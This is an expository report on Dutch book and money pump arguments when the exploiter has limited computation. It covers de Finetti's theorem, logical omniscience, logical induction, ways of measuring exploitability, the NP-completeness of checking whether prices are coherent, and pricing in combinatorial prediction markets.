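# Dutch books and money pumps run by computationally bounded exploiters

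## Dutch books, money pumps and the assumption that the agent knows all logic

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money in every possible world. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it held at the start and less money. Philosophers and economists use Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. They use money pumps to argue that preferences should not be circular and, with more work, that preferences should fit expected utility theory, on which an agent ranks its options by their probability-weighted average value. The literature has many names for the party offering the bets or trades, and this report uses "exploiter" for all of them.

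Dutch book and money pump arguments rest on secure mathematics and a very strong assumption. By their standard, an agent is faulty if any exploiter could beat it, even one who knows the answer to every mathematical question. No person or computer program meets that standard. A weaker standard requires only that the agent withstand exploiters with limited time and memory.

### Probabilities as prices

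A ticket pays $1 if some sentence A is true and nothing if it is false. An agent regards $0.60 as the fair price, meaning that it would buy or sell the ticket at that price. On the betting reading of probability, this is what it means for the agent to give A a probability of 60%. The philosopher Alan Hajek gives a simple example, in which a credence (degree of belief) of one half in heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents.

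Two assumptions turn this into a theory. The first is that the price scales with the payout, so an agent with credence p pays p × S for a ticket with payout S. The second is that the price of a bundle is the sum of the prices of its tickets, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle. Both assumptions are open to dispute (many people would stake sixty cents at odds they would refuse for sixty thousand dollars), but they are tolerable for small sums.

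Suppose the agent prices a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A at $0.60 each. The exploiter sells it both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out $1, so the agent loses $0.20 whether A is true or false. If the agent had priced each ticket at $0.40, the exploiter would have bought both for $0.80 and collected $1, and the agent would again have lost $0.20. The agent avoids both kinds of loss only if its prices add up to $1. The loss shrinks as the prices approach that total, but it stays certain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the agent pays $0.51 for each ticket, or $1.02 for a guaranteed $1. The exploiter can increase this two-cent loss by raising the stakes.

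Similar bets guarantee a loss for an agent whose prices break any other law of probability. An agent that prices a ticket above $1 or below zero loses money on that ticket alone. If two claims cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" has to equal the sum of their separate prices. Otherwise, the exploiter buys the cheaper side and sells the other. Frank Ramsey mentioned such a book only in passing, in his essay "Truth and Probability". Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea in 1937, called prices coherent when no Dutch book exists against them.

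### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti also gave Dutch books a geometric form, which replaces the separate recipes with one condition. The agent's prices for n sentences form a list, c. Each possible world is also a list, w, with a 1 for every true sentence and a 0 for every false one. For the pair A and not-A there are two worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The exploiter's book is a third list, S, giving the number of tickets of each kind that the agent buys, with negative numbers for tickets it sells. The agent pays S·c (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) and collects S·w. A Dutch book is an S for which S·w is less than S·c in every world w.

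By the theorem, no such S exists if and only if c is a weighted average of the possible worlds, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Those weights are a probability distribution over worlds, so coherent prices are the prices that some probability distribution would produce.

If c is a weighted average of the worlds, no book S can lose in every world, because the cost S·c is the same weighted average of the payoffs S·w, and an average cannot be larger than every number that went into it. For the converse, the weighted averages of the worlds form a shape with the worlds at its corners, called the convex hull. Suppose c lies outside the hull, and let c* be the point of the hull nearest to c. The book S = c − c* loses in every world, because the entire hull lies at or beyond c* in the direction from c to c*. For the agent above, the hull is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the prices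 (0.6, 0.6) lie off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (0.1, 0.1), which means equal numbers of tickets on A and on not-A. This is the book the exploiter sold.

The Dutch book theorem shows that an incoherent agent is vulnerable to a sure loss, not that it will actually lose money. The agent might refuse to bet, or never meet a clever exploiter. It might even meet a foolish one who offers the bets the wrong way round, in which case the same prices give the agent a sure gain (Hajek calls the mirror-image argument a "Czech Book"). A further premise is needed to connect vulnerability to irrationality. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* uses the norm that it is irrational for an agent to make decisions that lose money in every world it considers possible if it *can avoid* them. The condition that the agent can avoid them matters a good deal when it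 has limited time to think.

### Money pumps

The standard example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses three cups, A, B and C, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each improvement is worth more than $1 to it. The agent starts with A and accepts three offers from the exploiter in turn, trading A plus $1 for C, C plus $1 for B, and B plus $1 for A. It now has its original cup and is $3 poorer, and its preferences allow the exploiter to repeat the cycle. In the book's version, the first two trades are free and only the last carries a small charge, so the argument assumes very little about the agent beyond its cyclic preferences and a preference for more money over less.

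A money pump can also exploit preferences that aren't visibly circular. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work, builds one from the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, and also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Both choices look sensible. The pump uses two ten-sided dice to produce a number from 00 to 99. The first gamble pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and the second pays $5 million on 91 to 99. An agent that has both preferences and holds the first gamble will pay a penny to switch to the second. The exploiter then rolls the die for the tens digit. If it shows a 9, the choice is now between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to switch back. If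 it shows anything else, both gambles are worthless. Either way, the agent ends up one or two pennies worse off than if it had kept the first gamble throughout.

### Where unlimited computation enters

An exploiter could run every book and pump above with a little arithmetic. Coherence in "every possible world" demands more, because de Finetti's worlds are the logically possible ones, and a theorem is true in all of them, even if nobody has proved it yet. Its entry is therefore 1 in every list w, and since any weighted average of 1s is 1, the only coherent price for a ticket on it is $1. An agent that prices an unproved theorem at $0.50 will sell the ticket for $0.50 and owe $1 on it, which is a Dutch book made of one bet. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent with price q for a logical truth loses 1 − q for sure.

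So coherence requires what philosophers call logical omniscience, knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate how strange this is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. The laws of probability never let a statement be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian (an agent whose beliefs follow those laws) must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues also separate two ways of being unsure what a computer will print. If the output depends on an unseen coin toss, thinking cannot resolve the uncertainty, and probability theory handles this case well. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, thinking alone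 can resolve the uncertainty, but probability theory does not allow for being unsure before one has worked out the answer.

Suppose an agent prices ten tickets, one for each value that digit could take, at $0.10 each. The prices sum to $1, and someone who has not worked out the digit will find nothing wrong with them. Logically, though, there is only one possible world, a list with a single 1 and nine 0s. De Finetti's solid shape has shrunk to a point, and the only coherent prices are $1 for the winning ticket and $0 for the others. An exploiter who has computed the digit buys the winning ticket for $0.10 and collects $1. An exploiter who has not computed it does not know which ticket to buy, and one who picks at random will break even on average. The agent's prices are the same in both cases, so the difference depends entirely on what the exploiter has computed. Kennedy and Chihara made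 a related point in a 1979 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites: even an agent forced to bet may keep its money if making book against it requires knowing a very complicated logical truth.

The classical standard is also a bad guide for an agent in this position. Suppose the agent must post a price for a sentence that it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 guarantees a loss to an informed exploiter, while a price of exactly $0 or $1 might be correct. Judged by Dutch books alone, the agent does better to guess $0 or $1 than to post an intermediate price, though the intermediate price is plainly the one that fits its evidence. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a similar problem for choices between options, in which an agent can take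 either a sure 0.6 or the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, but the calculation is probably out of reach for any real machine. Nearly everyone's intuition is to treat the digit like a coin flip, worth 0.5, and take the 0.6, and the theory cannot account for that intuition.

Asking for less logic softens the demand to some extent. If coherence requires a price of $1 only for the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), an agent can in principle check any sentence by going through every combination of true and false, however long that takes. But an agent that is coherent in this sense can still lose for certain, for instance by betting against "if b has property F, then something has property F", a logical truth outside propositional logic. If coherence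 covers all logical truths, no mechanical procedure decides in general which sentences those are, so an agent has no general way to check its own prices, even with unlimited time.

Ordinary mathematical thinking makes things worse, because the agent's prices change as it thinks. Arbital describes an agent asked about a theorem A and then about "A and B", where B is a lemma that would help to prove A. Being reminded of B can raise the agent's confidence, so that it gives the conjunction a higher probability than it gave A alone. If, for illustration, the agent sells a ticket on A for $0.30 and then buys one on "A and B" for $0.50, an exploiter who foresaw the effect gains at least $0.20, since the ticket on A pays whenever the other one does. Arbital seems right to conclude that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any bounded agent to achieve.

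Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967, Leonard Savage raised the case of a person betting on a remote digit of π, and Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard that would hold an agent only to the implications it had established. Daniel Garber elaborated Hacking's idea in 1983. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rule in this way does not settle what price a sentence should have before it is proved. They address this with logical induction, which evaluates prices by whether an efficient trading strategy could exploit them.

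### Measuring limited computation

"Efficient" here means running in polynomial time, a term from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that counts how many steps a problem takes as the input grows. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for inputs of length n, it needs at most about n^k steps for some fixed k. For example, long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² single-digit products. By contrast, running through every possible world for n unrelated sentences takes 2^n steps. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about forty trillion years. The definition is crude, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. Most of the theory uses it anyway because it is convenient for proofs.

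NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that anyone can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether some route visits every city on a map in under 1,000 kilometres. Anyone given a route can check it by adding up the distances, but nobody knows a method that finds such a route in polynomial time on every map. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

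An exploiter can profit without a faster computer than the agent's by choosing a problem that is easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, hard to solve. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for recovering them from the product on a non-quantum computer. Suppose an exploiter picks two such primes, publishes the product and invites bets on the last digit of the smaller one. That digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and an agent that cannot factor the product reasonably charges $0.25 for a ticket on each digit that pays $1 if correct. The exploiter buys the winning ticket and makes a sure $0.75.

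## What it means to be unexploitable by a limited opponent

Saying which exploiters can profit from an agent is more informative than calling it irrational because it cannot factor a 600-digit number. A class of exploiters is a set of strategies that share some limit on time, memory or size of bet. An agent is unexploitable relative to that class if no strategy in it can profit from the agent, in a stated sense of "profit". The classical standard is the special case in which the class contains every strategy and profit means a gain in every logically possible world.

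The claim that an agent is safe from limited exploiters can mean quite different things, depending on five choices: what the agent has to trade, how much time and memory the exploiter has, what the exploiter can see, how much it may lose on the way, and what counts as a profit.

### The five choices

An agent that may turn down every bet is safe from everyone. Most of the theory therefore makes the agent a market maker, which must buy or sell any ticket at its listed price, as Garrabrant and colleagues do for logical sentences. A softer rule lets the agent buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, restates Peter Walley's result that such an agent avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of prices fits between its two quotes on every ticket. If it buys at $0.40 and sells at $0.60, both for A and for not-A, it is safe, because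 $0.50 for each fits. If it buys at $0.55 and sells at $0.65, the exploiter can sell it both tickets for $1.10, and together they pay only $1. Quotes of $0 and $1 on everything are safe against any opponent but give no information, so a claim of unexploitability means little without some rule about how wide the gap may be.

The exploiter is usually limited to polynomial time. In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2018) instead limit memory, so that a strategy can depend only on the last m price changes. Dragonevskiy limits the number of tickets in a book.

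When there is only one question, a limit on running time doesn't protect the agent, because a fast program can have the right answer written into it. For the ten tickets on the 87,653rd digit of π, ten programs could each print "buy the ticket on" followed by a different digit. All ten run in an instant, and one of them beats the agent. The limit starts to matter when a single program has to face an endless series of questions. Garrabrant and colleagues define a program as efficient if, given the number of the day, n, it produces its trading strategy for that day in time polynomial in n. They add that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

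The exploiter with the two primes won by knowing something the agent did not. Whether a class includes such an exploiter depends less on speed than on whether exploiters may choose the questions and keep secrets. A fixed, deterministic program has no lasting secrets, since an agent with enough time could run the same program and get the same primes. The agent may also have secrets, such as its future prices, but an exploiter that can read the agent's program and has time to run it can compute tomorrow's prices today. In logical induction, the traders see the full history of prices, including today's, though only to finite precision.

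Without a limit on the exploiter's losses, an old gambling system would "exploit" even an agent whose prices were perfectly fair. Someone who bets $1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss will, with probability 1, end up $1 ahead. But after ten straight losses, that person is $1,023 down and needs another $1,024 for the next bet. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this system out by requiring the trader's net worth to stay above some fixed floor.

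A cap on liabilities also limits how much an exploiter can take from an incoherent agent. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a forecaster whose present price for a payoff differs from the price it expects to set after learning more. If D is the largest difference between the probabilities the two valuations give any event, an exploiter can force a sure loss of at most D/(1 + D) of initial wealth, or about 9% when D = 0.10.

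The strictest meaning of profit is a sure gain, one made in every possible world. Even this definition leaves open whether tiny sums count. Suppose someone will draw a positive whole number n, with no upper limit, and the agent is willing to give away 1/n dollars. The agent is certain to lose money, but the exploiter can't count on winning at least any particular positive amount. De Finetti came to think that such losses had no practical importance. According to *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018), his *Theory of Probability* requires only that an agent can get arbitrarily close to breaking even.

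A strategy with an edge profits on average but sometimes loses. Hasanhodzic and colleagues measure a strategy's average gain as the expected number of right guesses about whether the price will rise or fall, minus the expected number of wrong ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a third meaning, in which a trader exploits the agent if the trader's net worth is bounded below but not above. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until a proof appears on day t, the trader's net worth has to be calculated for worlds in which the sentence is false as well as those in which it is true. In the false worlds, the trader has lost everything it paid, which is at most $0.50 × t. Once the proof rules out those worlds, each ticket is worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by $0.50 a day forever. By this definition, a trader that took $1,000 from the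 agent once and then stopped would not have exploited it.

### Measuring exploitability in a single round

For one round of bets and sure gains, there is an exact measure. Let c be the list of the agent's prices and w a possible world, as in de Finetti's theorem, and let x list the exploiter's holdings, positive for tickets it buys from the agent and negative for tickets it sells to the agent. (This is the earlier book S with the signs reversed, since S recorded the agent's side.) In world w, the exploiter makes xᵢ(wᵢ − cᵢ) on ticket i, its holding times the payoff minus the price. The exploitability of the prices is

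max over x with |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1 of [ min over worlds w of Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − cᵢ) ].

The exploiter picks the portfolio with the highest worst-case profit, trading at most one ticket in total. The cap keeps that profit finite, because doubling every stake in a Dutch book doubles the profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this method in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to score language models' forecasts.

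Prices of $0.60 on A and $0.60 on not-A have an exploitability of 0.10. The exploiter sells half a ticket of each for $0.60 in total and pays out $0.50 on whichever half wins. No portfolio of total size 1 guarantees a larger profit. If A has a 50% chance of being true, each ticket is overpriced by $0.10, so such a portfolio makes at most $0.10 on average, and its worst outcome cannot be better than its average.

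In general, exploitability equals the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest coherent prices, measured by the largest gap on any single ticket. The argument just given proves half of this, that exploitability is at most that distance. If some coherent prices are within d of the agent's on every ticket, then under the probability distribution that yields those coherent prices, any portfolio of size 1 gains at most d on average, so no sure gain can exceed d.

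The other half uses a game. The exploiter picks a portfolio, and an opponent picks a probability distribution over worlds to minimize the exploiter's average gain. By the minimax theorem, the game has the same value whoever moves first. If the exploiter moves first, the opponent picks the world that is worst for the exploiter, and the value is the exploitability. If the opponent moves first, the exploiter puts its whole stake on the ticket with the largest gap between the agent's price and the opponent's probability. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that minimizes this largest gap, so the value is the distance. An agent with an exploitability of 0.10 could therefore become coherent without moving any price by more than ten cents.

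This equality predates its use on language models. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved a version that also covers price intervals and conditional bets, and credit Robert Nau with similar results. They also show that the agent's loss and the matching distance depend on the cap. If the exploiter may trade up to one ticket of each kind, the agent loses $0.20 at the $0.60 prices, and the matching distance is the sum of the gaps instead of the largest gap. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) notes that the sum is weighted when the caps differ from ticket to ticket.

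*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) divides the sure loss by a normalization that depends on whose side of the bet one takes. One option is the money each party has at risk. In the $0.60 book, the agent can lose $0.60 on each ticket and the exploiter $0.40, so the $0.20 sure loss is about 17% of the agent's $1.20, 25% of the exploiter's $0.80, and 10% of the two together. Comparing exploitability figures from different papers therefore requires checking their denominators first.

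### Larger classes of exploiters

A limited exploiter chooses x from a smaller set of portfolios than an unlimited one does. Enlarging the set can't lower an agent's exploitability, which is a maximum over the set, because every portfolio that was available before is still available.

One of Andrews and Sarkar's examples shows the difference. A language model forecast a stock's daily return, in units of its recent standard deviation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. Any two of these probabilities are coherent, so an exploiter who can combine only two tickets cannot guarantee a profit. An exploiter who can combine three buys a third of a ticket on each half of the range from −1 to 1, sells a third of a ticket on the whole range, and makes about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

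A class can also be too small in less obvious ways. The philosopher Julia Staffel proposed a measure in which the exploiter buys exactly one ticket on each claim, sells one, or does neither. De Bona and Finger proved that some incoherent agents are immune to every book of this kind, and they repaired the measure by allowing fractions of a ticket. An agent can therefore be incoherent and still have zero exploitability against a small class, and any figure measured with a limited exploiter is a lower bound on what a less limited one could take.

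### Whose computation is limited

The definition of unexploitability limits the exploiter's computation but not the agent's. These are separate limits, although the main reason for limiting the exploiter is to give a limited agent a standard it has some hope of meeting. A limited agent has no such hope against an unlimited exploiter, which is the situation in the classical theory. The exploiter's computing power makes no difference to an unlimited agent, because that agent can work out every answer.

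When both the agent and the exploiter have limited computing power, how much the agent needs to compute depends on what the bets are about. Suppose the bets on day n are about the digit of π in position 10ⁿ. Known methods for computing that digit take time exponential in n, which is too long for a polynomial-time exploiter. If these digits look random to every such exploiter, which is plausible but unproven, the agent can price a $1 ticket on each of the ten possible digits at $0.10 every day and be safe without computing anything. If the bets are instead about whether a given n-digit number is even, the exploiter can check the last digit, so the agent needs to check it too.

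An agent need not be omniscient to be safe on every question, but it must out-compute each of its opponents. By the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in complexity theory, a computer can solve some problems in about n⁴ steps but not in n³. An agent that runs in n³ steps will repeatedly misprice questions about these problems, and a somewhat slower exploiter that has the answers will profit. So an agent must run in more than polynomial time to withstand all polynomial-time exploiters on all questions.

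### Sure gains that look like bad luck

With coins, a sure gain and an edge are easy to tell apart. The exploiter in the $0.60 book has a sure gain because it cannot lose. An exploiter that knows a coin lands heads 60% of the time and buys tickets on heads at $0.50 has an edge, since it makes $0.10 per toss on average but can lose on any given toss.

In mathematics, the same trade can look like a sure gain to the exploiter and ordinary bad luck to the agent. The exploiter who had computed the digit of π was certain to gain $0.90, but the agent sees only a stranger winning a bet with a one in ten chance. The exploitability formula can give either result, depending on which worlds the minimum is taken over. If there are ten worlds, one for each digit, the agent's prices are coherent and their exploitability is 0, but if the only world is the one that logic permits, their exploitability is 0.90.

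After a single loss, the agent can hardly tell whether the buyer calculated the digit or guessed it. But if the same buyer picks the right digit twenty times in a row, the chance of doing so by luck is one in 10²⁰, and the agent has reason to adjust its prices when that buyer appears, even though it still can't compute the digits.

Some exploiters fall between the two cases. Suppose an exploiter has a quick test for some property of large numbers that gives the right answer nine times in ten, and the agent prices every ticket on such a question at $0.50. By following the test, the exploiter makes $0.40 per ticket on average. Whether a given number has the property isn't random, so each ticket is certain either to win $0.50 or to lose $0.50, but the exploiter doesn't know which. It therefore has an edge only on average over a series of questions, or in expectation given its own uncertainty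 about each one.

This makes sure gain an awkward standard for a limited agent. If the minimum is taken over all logically possible worlds, the standard again requires logical omniscience. If it is taken over the worlds that the agent has not yet ruled out, the buyer who computes digits of π never counts as exploiting anyone. Some absurd agents also meet the standard. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Almost anyone has an edge against that forecaster, even though no one has a sure gain.

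Over many rounds the distinction matters less, because an exploiter can turn a lasting edge into an unlimited gain at limited risk by staking a fixed share of its capital on each bet. For example, a bettor that starts with $100, stakes a tenth of its capital on each even-odds bet, and wins six bets in every ten multiplies its capital by about 1.16 every ten bets. It can never lose more than its initial $100.

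## How hard it is to find a Dutch book

Suppose an agent posts a price of $0.50 on each of three unrelated sentences, A, B and C. It also takes bets that A and B differ, that B and C differ, and that A and C differ, where two sentences differ if one is true and the other false. Each of these tickets costs $0.90. Anyone who checks two sentences at a time will find nothing wrong. For A and B, the agent's prices match a 45% chance that only A is true, a 45% chance that only B is true, a 5% chance that both are, and a 5% chance that neither is. The same numbers work for the other two pairs.

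The three "differ" tickets together still make a Dutch book. There are only two truth values, so at least two of the three sentences must share one, and at most two of the tickets can pay. An exploiter who sells the agent one of each takes in $2.70 and pays out at most $2, for a sure gain of at least $0.70. That is about $0.23 per ticket. No book does better, because lowering each "differ" price by that amount, to about $0.67, would make the agent coherent. (Equal weights on the six worlds in which the sentences don't all agree give those prices.)

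An exploiter can write out all eight worlds for three sentences and find a Dutch book by inspection. A hundred unrelated sentences give 2^100 worlds, which is too many to write out, so the exploiter needs a better method.

### Checking prices is NP-complete

Logicians call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability. The task is to decide whether any probability distribution over the possible worlds yields a given set of prices for sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". By de Finetti's theorem, a Dutch book exists exactly when no distribution does. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the problem to George Boole and credits Nils Nilsson with bringing it to computer scientists in 1986. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete.

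*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a one-step proof that checking whether prices are coherent is hard. Satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some world makes every sentence on a list true. If every sentence on the list is priced at $1, the prices are coherent only if some distribution gives all the sentences probability 1, and then any world with positive weight makes them all true. A fast method for checking prices would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too.

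Showing that the problem belongs to NP requires a short proof of coherence for any coherent prices. A full distribution over 2^100 worlds is too long, but by a theorem of Carathéodory, any weighted average of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. Coherent prices on n tickets therefore always match some distribution over at most n + 1 worlds. For the six tickets on A, B and C, seven worlds are always enough. An agent that knows such a distribution can publish the worlds and their weights, and anyone can then work out which tickets pay in each world and check that the weighted averages equal the prices.

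The problem stays hard even for some kinds of sentence that make ordinary satisfiability easy. One example comes from "differ" tickets, each of which pays if two sentences have different truth values. An exploiter can easily check whether all the tickets in a collection can pay at once by calling one sentence true, calling every sentence that must differ from it false, and continuing until every sentence has a truth value or a contradiction appears. But an exploiter who wants to sell one of each ticket needs to know the largest number that can pay at once, and finding that number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. Itamar Pitowsky reached the same conclusion about coherence in 1991 by studying the geometry of coherent prices for pairs of events.

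Checking bets is no easier when they are based on sets of probability distributions or on conditional probabilities. *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* (2014) considers an agent that has a set of distributions instead of one and states the highest probability that any of them gives to a sentence. Deciding whether such statements are consistent is again NP-complete. For conditional probabilities, *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* reports a result of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo that the problem remains NP-complete unless a single constraint can combine probabilities with different conditions. In that case it becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

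### Holding a Dutch book without being able to prove it

A Dutch book can be written down briefly, as one number for each ticket, but to confirm that it is a Dutch book, an exploiter has to know that it wins in every world. A single losing world is a short proof that a set of bets is not a Dutch book, but nobody knows of an equally short proof that no losing world exists.

The class coNP consists of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checked proofs. Deciding whether a set of prices is coherent is NP-complete, so if every incoherent set had a short, quickly checked proof of its incoherence, NP and coNP would be equal. Most computer scientists think they are different, though this too is unproved.

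The proof that the exploiter must profit is short for A, B and C, because two of three sentences must share a truth value. A collection of several thousand "differ" tickets on a few hundred sentences may have no proof much shorter than a search through the worlds. An exploiter could sell the whole collection and be logically certain to profit, yet have no way to show this to a lender. It could report only that the book won in every world it tried, which is also true of many books that lose in some other world.

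### Exploiters limited to a few tickets

Dragonevskiy limits exploiters to books of at most k tickets connected by a rule on a fixed list of inferences. The main theorem describes a hierarchy of such classes. At each level, exploitability is still a distance to the nearest coherent prices, but it is measured separately within each permitted group of k tickets, and the largest result is used. This works because a book on three tickets, for example, depends only on what those three tickets pay. Exploitability reaches its full value once the exploiter may use all the tickets together.

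For a fixed group size k, the number of groups grows polynomially with the number of tickets. A hundred tickets form 161,700 groups of three, and the tickets in each group can pay in at most eight combinations, so a computer can check them all quickly. This assumes that the exploiter knows which of the eight combinations are logically possible. If the sentences are long, finding that out may require solving a satisfiability problem, even for one ticket. The polynomial bound holds when the list of rules supplies the possible combinations, as it does for "A" and "not A".

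The Dutch book in the opening example needs only three tickets, but others need many more. In one such book, 101 sentences form a ring, and each has a ticket, priced at $1, that pays $1 if the sentence and the next one differ in truth value. Any 100 of these tickets can all pay, since true and false can alternate along the chain, but all 101 cannot, because 101 is odd. An exploiter must therefore sell all 101 tickets to guarantee a gain, which is at least $1.

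A loss of $1 on 101 tickets is small, but an agent can lose far more on some networks of "differ" tickets. For any k, there are networks in which every group of k tickets could pay together, although no world makes much more than half of all the tickets pay. An agent that prices every ticket at $1 then has no guaranteed loss against an exploiter limited to k tickets, but is certain to lose almost $0.50 a ticket to one who can sell it the whole set. So even if an agent avoids every small book, that puts almost no limit on how much it could lose to a large one.

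Dragonevskiy claims little of the mathematics as new. The hardness result comes from Georgakopoulos and co-authors and from Pitowsky. Sherali and Adams (1990) and Wainwright and Jordan (2008) also replace one global condition with many small ones. Sherali and Adams's version is stricter, since it also requires the distributions for overlapping groups to agree. Dragonevskiy adds the translation between limited exploiters and these local conditions, and a way of training language models against such exploiters.

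A bounded agent can choose coherent prices with little computation, even though it is hard to check prices that someone else has chosen. The agent can keep a list of a thousand worlds and price every ticket at the share of those worlds in which the ticket pays. These prices come from a probability distribution, so no exploiter, however powerful, can make a Dutch book from these tickets. Dragonevskiy also concludes that any bounded agent can be coherent only up to some rung of the ladder, but that doesn't follow, because an agent can price tickets this way.

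This agent's prices may be poor. If a sentence is false in all thousand worlds, the agent will sell tickets on it for nothing, even if it has a one in five thousand chance of being true. The hard part is being coherent while also respecting everything the agent knows. If it knows that a long list of sentences is true, finding even one world that fits them all is the satisfiability problem again.

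### Bets that an agent can verify with squares

An agent may also be unable to tell that a complicated bet can't lose. In *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017) propose a standard that requires an agent to judge correctly only the bets it can check with little computation.

In their setting, the unknown is a list of real numbers x₁, …, xₙ, and a bet pays the agent the value of some polynomial in those numbers (if the value is negative, the agent pays). The classical theory requires an agent to accept every bet that never loses and to refuse every bet that always does. Deciding whether a polynomial ever falls below zero is NP-hard in general, but one kind of polynomial is easy to clear. A sum of squares can't be negative. For example,

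4x₁⁴ + 4x₁³x₂ − 3x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴ = (2x₁² − 2x₂² + x₁x₂)² + (x₂² + 2x₁x₂)².

The right side shows that the left side is safe despite its minus sign. Testing whether a polynomial can be written as a sum of squares takes polynomial time. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require the agent to accept every sum of squares and to refuse every sure loss whose negative is a sum of squares. They keep the classical rules for adding and rescaling acceptable bets.

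An agent can meet this standard and still accept some sure losses. Consider a bet that pays, in dollars, the value of the polynomial 1 + x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − x₁²x₂². The polynomial's lowest value is 26/27, when x₁² and x₂² are both 1/3, so the bet always pays at least $0.96. But the polynomial isn't a sum of squares, and Benavoli and colleagues construct valuations, permitted by their rules, on which the bet is worth −$31. An agent with those valuations would accept the other side of the bet and be certain to lose at least $0.96. No probability distribution matches these valuations, which correspond to weights on possible worlds, some of them negative. Negative probabilities are a sign of incoherence in the classical theory, but here they result from letting the agent ignore losses that take too much computation to detect.

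The sum-of-squares rules approximate classical prices better. If the bets an agent has already accepted contain no sure loss, these rules never have it pay more for a further bet than the classical theory would allow. It then errs by being too cautious and passes up some good bets. However, the agent may be unable to confirm that its existing bets contain no sure loss.

In the follow-up *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) extend the idea to other polynomial-time tests for bets that never lose. One of their models has two coins that always land the same way, although no ordinary shared cause could explain the match. They regard quantum theory as another model of this type, which is a much more ambitious claim.

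### Pricing every outcome of a horse race

Designers of prediction markets face the same problem in practice. A combinatorial prediction market takes bets on logically related events, such as which horse finishes third and whether one horse beats another. The operator can rule out Dutch books by having a program quote all prices from one probability distribution over finishing orders. A common choice is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold q_ω tickets on outcome ω, the price of another small amount is

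p_ω = e^(q_ω/b) / Σ_τ e^(q_τ/b),

where the sum runs over all outcomes τ and b is a number that the operator sets. A larger b makes prices move more slowly. If nobody holds tickets at the start, the operator can lose at most b × ln N in a market with N outcomes. A race between 20 horses has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible finishing orders, yet the operator's maximum loss is only about 42b.

The sum, on the other hand, has 2.4 × 10^18 terms. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved that computing the prices is #P-hard even when traders may make only simple bets, of the form "horse A finishes in position 3". #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, and counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. For example, given a list of the positions open to each horse, a computer can quickly find one finishing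 order that fits, but no fast way to count them all is known. Chen and colleagues show that if traders bought tickets in suitable amounts, anyone could work out this count from the resulting prices.

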